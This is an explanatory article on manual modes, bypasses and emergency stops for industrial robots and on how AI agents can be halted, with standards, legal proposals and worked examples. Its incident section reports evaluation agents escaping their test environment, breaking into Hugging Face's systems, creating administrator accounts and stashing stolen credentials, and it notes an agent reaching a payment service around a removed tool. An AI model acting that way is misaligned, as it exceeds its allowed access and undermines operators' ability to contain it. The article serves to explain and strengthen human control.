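# Maintenance modes and manual override in robots and AI systems

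## How robots and industrial machines are put under manual control

Machines that run themselves usually also let a person take over some or all of the control. A factory robot has a manual mode in which a technician can move its arm a few millimetres at a time. A chemical plant has switches that suspend one automatic shutdown while someone tests it. Pilots can disconnect an autopilot. The operator of an AI agent (an AI model joined to a program that carries out its requests through tools, accounts and networks) can at least end the program. A maintenance mode is a mode for inspection, teaching or repair that changes or suspends some of the machine's normal functions or protections. An override is any human command that takes precedence over what the machine's own control system is doing. The most familiar override is the emergency stop, which a person triggers with a single action and which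 takes precedence over every other function.

Designers disagree about how much these controls should offer. Some want one simple stop that depends on nothing else in the machine. Others want a range of interventions, from a small correction to a full halt, and a view of the machine's internal state. There is also a case for machines that limit what their operators can do. Designers of industrial robots have had to settle much of this in practice, because people have to work within reach of the robots.

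Three international standards contain most of the rules. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot by itself, and Part 2 covers the finished cell with its fences, grippers and conveyors. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines, including the ways a machine can stop. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed the new edition in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow it can presume conformity with the safety law it covers. The United States has adopted it as R15.06-2025. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for US workplace-safety inspectors, is the most readable public account of the practice, but it is still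 based on the 2012 American version.

### Correcting a taught position

A robot might lift castings off a conveyor and set them in a press. Its program is largely a list of positions, which someone taught it by moving the arm to each point and storing the coordinates. After a change of gripper, the arm stops four millimetres too far to the left and the castings jam. To correct that one position, a technician has to be inside the fence, where she can see the gap between gripper and casting, and the power has to be on so that the arm can move to the new point.

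She begins with a normal stop, the kind an operator would use at the end of a shift. The 2025 standard calls for a safety function for this purpose, which should halt the machine without, for instance, dropping the load. IBF Solutions adds that the function should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop as an everyday off switch.

The robot's mode selector must lock in each position, and each position must be clearly identifiable and permit only one operating mode, according to ANSI's summary in *ISO 10218-1:2025*. The selector can be a key switch or an access code that restricts certain functions. This is a simple form of privileged access, the right to use controls that ordinary users do not have. If the technician turns the key to manual and keeps it in her pocket, nobody without a second key can return the robot to automatic while she is inside.

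Turning the key also changes which protections are active. Opening the gate stops the robot in automatic mode but not in manual mode, so that a technician can work inside with the drives on. The *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 robot controller lists separate safety inputs for stops that act only in automatic mode, stops that act in both modes, and the emergency stop. If an engineer connects the gate switch to an automatic-mode input, the technician can walk through the gate in manual mode without stopping the robot. OSHA warns that manual mode can bring additional hazards because some safeguards may not work as they do in automatic mode. Low speed and a special hand-held switch have to compensate for the reduced protection.

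A worker who enters a robot's work area carries a teach pendant, a portable control station with a screen and keys for moving the arm. Under the principle OSHA calls single point of control, motion can start only from the pendant while it is in use, and no other source can override it. A colleague at the panel outside therefore cannot start the arm. The worker can use the pendant to turn one joint, move the gripper along a straight line, store a point, or step through the program one line at a time. OSHA's list of errors includes a common misunderstanding in which the worker commands a move to the left but the arm goes right, because the robot hangs overhead or is otherwise oriented differently from the worker.

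All this time she is holding the enabling device, a three-position switch that manufacturers often build into the pendant. If she releases the switch or squeezes it past the middle position, the arm cannot move. The arm moves only while she presses the switch lightly to the middle and also gives a motion command.

The third position protects a person who clenches the switch. A plain dead man's handle, which is on when gripped and off when released, protects someone who faints, falls or drops the pendant. But someone startled by the arm may tighten her grip, and an electric shock can contract the muscles of the hand so that she can't let go. A two-position switch would keep the robot on in both cases. A three-position switch stops the arm whether she lets go or clenches, and lets it move only under a moderate, deliberate hold, which Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Installation* describes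 as a controlled grip. When the hand relaxes from a full squeeze back through the middle position, the switch has to stay off until she releases it completely and starts again. Otherwise, a hand that clenched and then loosened would restart the arm.

If the enabling signal is lost, the robot's safety functions carry out a protective stop without any further decision by the operator. OSHA notes that if the cell's builders have connected the enabling device to other equipment, the operator's grip on the device controls that equipment too.

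Once she has stored the new position, she leaves, closes the gate and presses a reset button, which should be outside the fence where she can see the whole cell. Pressing it confirms that the cell is clear but does not start the robot. To do that, she turns the key back to automatic and gives a separate start command. The steps are separate because someone may still be inside after the gate is closed. OSHA records a case in which a robot struck a service worker because it was able to resume by itself once a sensor had been cleaned. ISO 10218-1 has a separate clause on restart interlocks and resets, with an annex on how to implement them.

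### The limit of 250 millimetres per second

The speed limit for this kind of work has changed little since the 1980s. In a September 1987 instruction, OSHA (1987) cited the 1986 American standard's recommendation of ten inches per second, rounded to 250 mm/s in metric. The agency's present manual has the same figure. ISO 10218-2:2025, in the extract that IBF Solutions prints, makes reduced speed a mandatory safety function with a ceiling "no greater than 250 mm/s".

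The newer texts are more explicit about how the speed must be checked. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, the company's safety specialist Christian Leng welcomed a clarification that Class II robots need safe monitoring of their speed in this mode. Class II includes every industrial robot except those too weak to pose a significant hazard. A safety function must therefore monitor the speed, even if the program moving the arm already keeps it slow.

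A small calculation shows what the limit buys. Let 0.7 seconds pass between the moment the arm sets off in the wrong direction and the moment it stands still, counting both the technician's reaction and the machine's stopping time. The figure is an assumption for illustration. The arm can travel no further than its speed multiplied by that interval:

- at 250 mm/s, 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 m, roughly the length of a hand;
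- at 2 m/s, a plausible speed in automatic running, 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 m.

Both distances are upper limits, because the arm slows during the last part of the interval. If the arm takes 0.5 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake evenly, the distances are 0.15 m and 1.2 m. The comparison still understates the danger at the higher speed, because a faster arm would normally need longer to brake. It also leaves out kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed, so the same arm at eight times the speed carries 64 times as much. Real cells need measured values for stopping time and distance, and ISO 10218-1 has a normative annex on measuring them.

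The low speed does little to protect someone whose fingers are already five centimetres from the fixture, and the limit does not cover every manual mode. ISO 10218-1 also specifies a manual high-speed mode, which suits what OSHA calls attended program verification, where a person inside the robot's reach watches the program run at its programmed speed. In that mode, the person's safety depends much more on the enabling device.

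### What the motors and brakes do

IEC 60204-1 sorts the ways a stop command can act on a motor into three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes them.

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors. They stop producing torque, but the arm is still moving at whatever speed it had. The standard's term for this is an uncontrolled stop. *Stop Categories* reproduces a note to the definition, which adds that the term implies nothing about the state of any mechanical or hydraulic brakes. Industrial arms commonly have spring-loaded brakes that need current to stay open, so cutting the power also clamps the joints. A machine without such brakes coasts until friction stops it, which can take minutes for a heavy flywheel.

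In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the motors brake the arm and goes off once the arm has stopped. The brakes then close on joints that are already still, which puts less stress on the gears and is less likely to shake the load loose. The drawback is that the stop depends on working drives for a fraction of a second. Designers commonly address this with a timer that cuts the power whether or not the arm has finished braking, and wenglor's *Stop Category* defines category 1 by its time-delayed disconnection.

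Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the power stays on. The motors hold the arm in place, the brakes can remain open, and work can resume without restarting the drives. OSHA describes its use in cells that people share with robots, where it is called monitored standstill. The arm halts when a sensor detects a person, and any movement of the arm during the standstill triggers an immediate stop. Keeping the power on lets the robot resume faster and reduces wear on its electrical contactors. The robot may resume automatically if sensors keep checking for people and find none.

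An emergency stop may not leave dangerous actuators under power, so it must be category 0 or 1. The clause on emergency stops, as the motor manufacturer JVL reprints it in a drive manual, leaves the choice between the two to a risk assessment and requires the stop to override all other functions and operations in all modes. wenglor reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode, which is too narrow because shared cells also use it for monitored standstill.

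### Five things that look like "off"

A stationary machine may be in any of several states, and anyone about to reach into it needs to know which one.

| | Who or what starts it | What it changes | Is it safe to reach in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance (manual) mode | A trained person with a key or code | Low speed and hand control replace some of the usual safeguards | Only under the mode's own rules, with the enabling device in hand |
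| Emergency stop | Anyone, with one action | Ends hazardous motion; power goes off at once or after braking | No: a reset can make the machine ready to start |
| Protective stop | A gate switch, light curtain or other safeguard | Ends the motion that the safeguard is there to control | For tasks that the cell's safeguards allow for |
| Bypass | An authorised person, usually for testing or repair | Suspends one protection while the machine may go on running | No: the machine has less protection than usual |
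| Lockout | The person doing the repair, with a padlock | Physically separates the machine from its energy | Yes, after releasing stored energy and checking |

The emergency stop and the protective stop can use the same motors and brakes, and both may be category 0 or 1. The emergency stop relies on a person to notice the danger, while a protective stop can be triggered automatically, for example when someone opens a gate. IBF Solutions lists the default reliability figures in ISO 10218-2:2025 as performance level c for the emergency stop and the stricter level d for the protective stop. In the underlying standard for control systems, level c corresponds to between one and three dangerous failures per million hours, and level d to fewer than one, so the emergency stop may be the less reliable of the two. This ranking fits how people use them, since workers open the gate many times a day and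 trust the robot to halt each time, whereas the emergency stop is a backup for when other measures have failed. A designer may depart from the defaults only after a more extensive risk assessment.

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also has separate headings for normal stop, operational stop and emergency stop.

Unlike the other methods, lockout does not pass through the control system. Under OSHA's rule on hazardous energy, the worker places a lock on an energy isolating device, which physically prevents energy from reaching the machine. Examples include a disconnect switch, a valve in a pipe and a block under a raised part. The rule states that push buttons, selector switches and similar control devices "are not energy isolating devices". J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* concludes that neither a power switch nor an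 emergency stop button amounts to lockout. A button only sends a signal to a circuit, and a welded contact, a software fault or another worker can reverse its effect. With lockout, the padlock stays shut until the worker who holds the key comes out of the machine and opens it.

After lockout, capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders still store energy, and a robot's arm can fall under its own weight if someone opens a brake. If the arm has pinned a person, the clamped brakes hold it in place and nobody can drive it away. ISO 10218-1 therefore has a clause on moving the robot without drive power.

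For the technician with the misplaced casting, the choice between manual mode and lockout depends on whether the robot has to move during the task. She would use manual mode to re-teach a point, which requires motion. If she were replacing a gearbox, the robot could stay still, so OSHA would have her isolate its energy sources first.

### Suspending one protection in a process plant

A refinery or chemical plant can't stop for repairs as easily as a robot can. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running systems, classes its shutdown as sequenced, unlike the simple stop of an escalator, because heaters, pumps and valves have to go off in the right order. To avoid a shutdown every time a sensor needs testing, operators bypass a single protective function while the rest of the plant keeps running under automatic control. This is nearly the reverse of a robot's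 manual mode, in which a person takes over the motion.

Consider a pressure vessel with three pressure transmitters. A safety controller, a separate controller whose only task is to detect danger and bring the plant to a safe state, closes the feed valve when at least two of the three report too high a pressure. To test one transmitter a technician must apply a false high pressure to it. The controller would count that as a vote for shutdown, and one stray reading from another transmitter would then stop the plant. So she bypasses the transmitter, in steps that a well-run site would lay down beforehand:

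1. She applies for a permit that names the transmitter, the reason, the people responsible and the hours. The shift supervisor signs it after checking that no other protection on the vessel is already out of service.
2. The two agree on a substitute measure. An operator may watch the other two gauges with orders to close the feed by hand at a stated pressure, or the plant may run at a lower pressure during the test.
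3. A key or password activates the bypass for that transmitter alone, and an indicator in the control room stays lit.
4. A timer starts. When the agreed period runs out an alarm sounds, and the supervisor must either end the bypass or justify an extension.
5. After the test a second person confirms that the transmitter is again reading the real pressure and that the bypass is off. Only then does the supervisor close the permit.

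The time limit on a bypass matters more than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each transmitter has a 1% chance (p) of failing to respond to a real overpressure, independently of the others. With all three in service, the shutdown fails only if at least two transmitters fail, which has a probability of 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.03%. If the bypass freezes one transmitter at a normal reading, both of the others have to work, and the probability of failure rises to 2p − p², or about 2%, which is some 67 times higher. A single four-hour bypass raises the year's average risk about 3% above its normal level, while a bypass forgotten for a month raises it to more than six times that level.

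The plant's designers could instead have the controller ignore the bypassed transmitter and close the valve when either of the other two reads high. The shutdown then fails only if both have failed, a 0.01% chance, which is lower than before the test began. But one false high reading would then stop the plant needlessly, which the bypass was meant to prevent. The 0.01% figure also assumes that the transmitters fail independently, which is optimistic because a single blocked pipe or bad calibration can disable all three.

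### What is left for everyone else

Everything described so far relies on a trained person. ISO 10218 is written for workplaces where employers keep the public out and the operators are working adults. Part 1 does not apply to service robots in public places or to consumer products.

Someone standing at the fence without the technician's key, pendant and training can only halt the machine, by pressing the emergency stop, opening the gate or turning off the main switch. They cannot slow it down, back it off by ten centimetres, keep it out of one corner of the cell, or see what it was about to do next. These controls are crude, with very few settings and effects that reach well beyond the fault. They are simple for a reason. Perez observes that people can recognise a hazard on an escalator without special expertise and press its red button without permission.

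Robots that work without safety fences show the same pattern. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes two emergency controls on the company's four-legged RBQ robot. A push button on its back heavily damps every joint, so the legs resist being pushed but do not respond to commands, and the robot may sink to the floor. A button in the app, labelled Emergency, cuts the power to all motors. The two controls have similar names but different effects, and a bystander could hardly guess which does what. Neither is guaranteed to keep the robot still. The company tells users to allow up to about a metre of stopping distance on flat ground, and it warns that the legs do not lock after a power cut, so the robot can slide or roll on a slope or stairs.

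Restarting the robot takes more work than stopping it. The user first turns the rear button clockwise to release it, which a passer-by could also do. The user then restores the robot's posture, for instance with the "Stance" command in the app, and finds the cause of the stop before operating the robot again.

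## How AI agents and models are stopped or taken over

A robot's emergency stop can be simple because the controller, motors and power supply are all in one cell. An AI agent's parts often run on computers that belong to different companies, and its work affects other people's computers as well. The effect of a stop therefore depends on where someone applies it.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to continue a text. The model only produces text, so it can't open a file or send a payment itself. A separate program, which developers often call a harness, sends the model a text containing the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model returns either an answer or a request, for example a line that names the payment tool, an account number and an amount. The harness checks the request, carries it out, adds the result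 to the record and sends the whole text back to the model. An agent that works for an hour may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

Between rounds the model does no work on the task. If the program stops sending text to the model, the agent stops, but the model keeps serving thousands of other customers. If the company that runs the model cuts off the service, the program may be left waiting with its passwords, its network connections and any jobs it has already started. The program and the model service are not always fully separate, because some model companies also run tools such as web search on their own servers, which the agent's operator can't access.

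An operator can also take over from an agent without shutting it down. The nearest equivalent to a robot's manual mode is a setting in which the agent shows each request to a person and waits for them to approve, refuse or correct it, much as a technician steps through a robot's program one line at a time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls this human-in-the-loop. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency distinguishes it from human-on-the-loop, where people watch and can intervene, and human-out-of-the-loop, where nobody reviews the work. An operator can also shut the agent down and finish the job by hand, using its log to see what it had already done.

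### Six places to intervene

There are many possible AI "kill switches", although legislators often speak of only one. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes switches at different levels, from the power supply up to the software. Each level has an owner with the technical means to act, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. The table applies this scheme to six points in an ordinary commercial agent.

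| Where | Who controls it | Narrowest and broadest action | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running task | The agent's operator | End one task, or every task | Jobs the agent has started elsewhere |
| Tool permissions | The operator or the tool's owner | Forbid one kind of request, or all tools | The agent, with whatever tools remain |
| Credentials | Whoever issues the key or account | Revoke one key, or every key in an organisation | The agent, and sessions that have not yet expired |
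| Network links | The operator, its cloud company or a network provider | Block one address, or all traffic | Work inside the agent's own machine |
| Model service | The company that runs the model | Block one customer, or withdraw the model | The agent's program, and copies of the model elsewhere |
| Chips and power | The owner of the data centre | Disconnect one chip, or the building | Other data centres |

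None of the six reaches an instruction that another system has already accepted.

Ending the task is the most direct of these actions and often the right first one, but other programs the agent has started, such as a scheduled job or a second agent, may keep running. Servers also commonly run software that restarts any program that ends unexpectedly, so if an operator kills the agent's process without switching off the restart, the agent may be running again within seconds.

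Tool permissions allow finer control. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that may review invoices but may not release money or change a supplier's bank details. The program or the payment service must enforce the restriction. Instructing the agent not to pay anyone does not block payments, and the NCSC warns against relying on such prompts alone. An agent can also use a general-purpose tool to bypass a narrow restriction. If the operator removes the payment tool but leaves the agent a command line and a valid payment key, the agent can still contact the payment service directly.

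An agent's credentials are the keys, passwords and logged-in sessions by which other systems recognise it and give it privileged access. Revoking a credential works even when nobody can find the machine running the agent, because the other systems refuse its requests. However, services often exchange a key for a temporary pass, which may stay valid after the key is revoked. If ten agents and two employees share one key, revoking it locks out all twelve. The NCSC therefore recommends that each agent have its own identity and that its credentials have the shortest workable lifetime. It also suggests that an intermediary add the credential to each outgoing request, so that the agent never holds it.

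The agency advises denying network connections by default and permitting only those on a list. At its most restrictive level, the model runs locally with no outside network. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds a recommendation to keep the agent's program, its supporting systems and the model service separate where possible. An operator can then cut the link between the program and the model without shutting down either for everyone else.

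A model company can cut off specific users only if it can distinguish them from others. It can block one customer's key in moments, but in June 2026 a US government order required Anthropic to sort users of its model Claude Fable 5 by nationality. Anthropic could not do this, so it withdrew the model from everyone. No company can control copies of a model that other people run on their own machines.

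Cutting the power is the oldest method, and it is easy at a single site. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, though he thought doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Cutting the power can also be imprecise, because in a large service one chip handles requests from many customers, and the service can send an agent's next request to a different chip. Disconnecting one chip may therefore interrupt other customers' work and leave the agent running. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a signal that every chip would have to receive each minute to keep working.

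The appropriate action depends on the incident. In CSET's examples, if a criminal misuses a commercial model, the company can block their network address or restrict access to the service. An agent that has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions at once, carried out by several owners. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would have to find out before ordering a stop: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Answering these questions takes time, and the agent may keep working meanwhile. An operator who has not settled in advance which intervention to use and who owns it will probably be left with the broadest action available.

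The NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 is the most direct official advice on preparing to stop an AI agent. The NCSC tells organisations that after an incident "you should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt the agent's activity immediately. According to Turner, the guidance adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and the infrastructure running its model. It also advises that named people should be responsible for the agent, and that it may be best to run early experiments in office hours, when someone is there to watch. The guidance has no legal force of its own, and the NCSC is working with partners on formal guidance to replace it.

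### A payment run stopped at 40 of 100

In this illustrative example with invented numbers, a company has an agent pay 100 suppliers €500 each. The agent's program sends the payment instructions one by one to a payment service, which forwards them to the bank in batches. At 14:00 an employee notices that the agent has been taking account numbers from an out-of-date file and ends the task. By then the program has sent 40 instructions.

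| State at 14:00 | Instructions | Value | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 25 | €12,500 | The money has arrived, and the company must ask for it back |
| Pending at the bank | 6 | €3,000 | They go through unless the bank agrees to a recall in time |
| Pending at the payment service | 9 | €4,500 | They go to the bank at 16:00 unless the company cancels them |
| Unsent | 60 | €30,000 | Nothing, unless someone restarts the run |

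Her stop dealt with only the last row. Each of the 40 instructions is now a record in another company's system, which will process it because it came from an authorised customer. That system doesn't check whether the sender is still running. According to the Gulf News article, a business that stops a payment agent still has to find out which payments have completed, which are pending and which it can still halt. The article adds that halting further changes to customer records does not correct the changes already made.

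A more drastic stop would not have helped. The 15 pending payments would still have gone through if she had cut the agent's network connection or the model company had switched off a data centre. Revoking the agent's payment key might even have done harm, if the company needed that key to cancel the nine instructions still waiting at the payment service. She has two hours to cancel those nine with her own login, which would cut the money at risk from €20,000 to €15,500. If she sees a quiet screen, assumes the problem is over and goes home, those nine payments will settle too.

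Restarting the run can duplicate a payment. Suppose she ended the program after it sent the fortieth instruction but before the payment service replied. The log then shows 39 confirmed payments, so an agent that resumes from it will send the fortieth again, and one supplier will get €1,000. Payment services commonly prevent this by having the program attach a unique reference to each instruction and refusing a second instruction with the same reference. Without such references, someone has to compare the log with the payment service's records line by line. Someone must also correct the file of account numbers, or the remaining 60 payments will repeat the original error.

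### How the intrusion into Hugging Face ended

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with certain safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Agents in these tests left their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which Perez cites.

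Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones. Several serious signals together revealed the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws the intruder had used to enter, removed its access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. At the time, it did not know whose agents they were or which model was behind them, so it could not have asked anyone to end the task or cut off the model. Of the six points in the table above, it could use only those on its own side, chiefly its credentials and its network.

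The clean-up also depended on having a model that Hugging Face could use. The company tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. It instead ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Agents in OpenAI's tests were still active, and on 19 July they were gaining further access to the company's own research systems. That day a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to one of the tests.

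According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server, and the source was known four days after the disclosure.

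OpenAI then had to stop its own agents, and it owned nearly everything involved: the programs, credentials, test network and models. It ended the active runs of the evaluation and blocked new ones. In the first hours of 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and the company at first blocked all outgoing network access for workloads in that research environment. By 23 July it had reports that no workload using the family of research models chiefly responsible was still running, and it had locked down the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) said in a public update dated 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted that model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version from the same family, which had been running with little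 traffic.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to a run of the same evaluation, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and made repairs. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the events that led to the Hugging Face breach began a day later. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

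Nothing in this record suggests that OpenAI was technically unable to end the run on 27 June; its staff judged that they didn't need to. Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, since later runs used the same kind of model, but it would have given investigators a reason to look harder before the next one. OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most severe monitoring alerts. Gulf News reports that staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

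Hugging Face had a different problem, which the NCSC's guidance addresses. The agency encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to attribute, for instance by using network addresses that anyone can look up or adding identifying information to outgoing messages. A victim could then call the operator within the hour. This would help most with agents that stray by accident. The agents at Hugging Face sent some of their traffic through other people's accounts and machines, so a label identifying it as OpenAI's might have been lost.

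### What the law requires

Few laws require that AI systems can be stopped. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

The best-known provision, Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing harm. Perez observes that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state. In the payment example, someone would have to decide whether the halt is safe with nine wrong payments still waiting to go out.

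The provision may not apply to that agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use lies in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that pays suppliers would probably meet neither condition. The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

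The United States has no federal law of this kind. Perez finds that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Throttling limits how much a system can do or how fast, so the bill includes at least one measure short of a halt. McEachran reports in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) that the sponsors introduced the bill in late July 2026 with a focus on systems that risk causing catastrophic damage. Hall reported on 15 September that it was still in committee, and CSET's guide of 12 November still describes kill-switch requirements as proposals. Some of these proposals would also let government officials order a stop.

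Two more bills followed in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the other, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 24 September.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 asking experts for recommendations, including on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work. The order does not itself require any developer to install one. IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that in Britain the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres.

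A legal duty alone would not provide a working control. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional. For agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. The proportions are rough because two language models classified the incidents, though they followed a protocol that Perez fixed in advance. The result still fits the payment example, where the employee had the right to stop the agent but could not recall the 25 payments that had settled.

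## The case for a simple, independent stop

An industrial robot may have hundreds of settings, but specialists in functional safety, the engineering of protective functions, deliberately limit its emergency stop to one action. They expect people to use the stop when the robot's own controls are already failing, perhaps in a way that nobody foresaw, and any feature added to the stop could also fail at that moment.

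### Separate from the system it stops

Suppose a machine's control system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to avoid an accident, and the stop fails once in every 1,000 uses. If the two fail independently, both fail once in every 1,000,000 times (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), so the stop makes an accident 1,000 times less likely.

Now suppose a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both. Such a cause then makes both fail once in 10,000 occasions (1/10 × 1/1,000). Chance coincidences among the other failures add less than one in a million, so the stop makes an accident only about ten times less likely.

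Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which is one fault that disables both the machine's normal control and the protection meant to catch its errors. A better button would hardly help, because even if the stop never failed by itself, the shared faults would still disable both systems once in 10,000 occasions. Cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would help far more, reducing joint failures to about once in 91,000 occasions.

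A robot's controls and its stop can fail together because of a shared power supply or sensor, a flooded cabinet, or a designer's mistaken idea of how the machine behaves. A stop button on the screen of the computer that runs the robot is the clearest example, because it stops working if the computer freezes.

Adding identical computers gives no defence against errors of design or implementation, as Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) point out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Three computers that run the same faulty program can vote unanimously for the wrong command. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), such faults are common in components that rely on machine learning.

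Canada's nuclear rules require a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control system and as isolated as possible from each other, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012). The Darlington power station in Ontario has two fully separate safety systems. Wassyng and colleagues noted in 2012 that manufacturers were pressing to relax the separation rule.

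### Two states or 4,096

A single stop button has two states, pressed and not pressed. A panel with twelve on/off settings has 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and testing each for one minute would take about 68 hours. If the machine also has twenty operating states, and the controls may act differently in each, full testing requires 81,920 tests for the panel and 40 for the button.

Testers rarely try every combination. If the twelve settings don't affect one another, testers only need to try each one on and off, which takes 24 trials. Fewer than ten well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings. But before relying on those tests, someone has to show that larger groups of settings don't interact, and an emergency is a likely time for an operator to set up a combination that nobody has tried.

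Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Wassyng and colleagues report that the safety systems at Darlington had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system had hundreds of thousands. They concede that lines of code are a poor measure of complexity, but the number of cases to check grows exponentially with a program's size, so a program ten times as long is much more than ten times as hard to verify. Engineers could use mathematical proofs to check small programs against their specifications with a rigour they could not yet achieve for large ones.

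Wassyng and colleagues also list the usual ways to simplify a system, and much of their list would describe an emergency stop: fewer features, fewer inputs and outputs, a rudimentary user interface, and few or no connections to other systems. In their view, separation leaves the plant's total complexity the same but makes the part that has to prevent the accident small enough to check.

### One button for everyone

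Someone facing twelve controls needs time to work out what is wrong, remember what each control does and pick one. Meanwhile, an arm moving at 2 m/s travels a metre every half-second. With a single button, the person only has to decide whether to press it, and a visitor can do that as well as a technician.

People may still fail to press a stop button. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button beside them. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. A panel with more choices probably would not have helped those riders. Anyone can also press a public button without cause, and a sudden halt can injure people on the steps.

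A simple stop also has fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. A button wired directly to the motors' power circuit has no password to steal and no network address to find. A setting that staff can change remotely needs software to receive the command and accounts to authorise it, and an intruder may be able to use both. Tampering with a speed limit or a bypass can also make a machine run dangerously, while pressing its stop can only halt it. For machines that are safe when halted, which not all are, this is merely a nuisance.

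### Why a cut wire stops the machine

In a typical machine, a small current flows in a loop through the contacts of every emergency stop button. The current holds a relay closed, which lets power reach the motors. Pressing any button forces its contacts apart and breaks the loop. The relay then opens and the motors lose power, either at once or after a short delay for braking. The main software is not part of this circuit, so the stop still works when the robot's computer has crashed or is sending wrong commands.

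A cut wire, a loose terminal or a dead power supply breaks the loop and stops the machine immediately. The company loses some production, but the staff learn about the fault that day. If pressing the button instead sent a current to trip the relay, a cut wire would have no effect until someone pressed the button in an emergency and nothing happened. Engineers call the loop fail-safe because its most likely failures leave the machine in a safe state.

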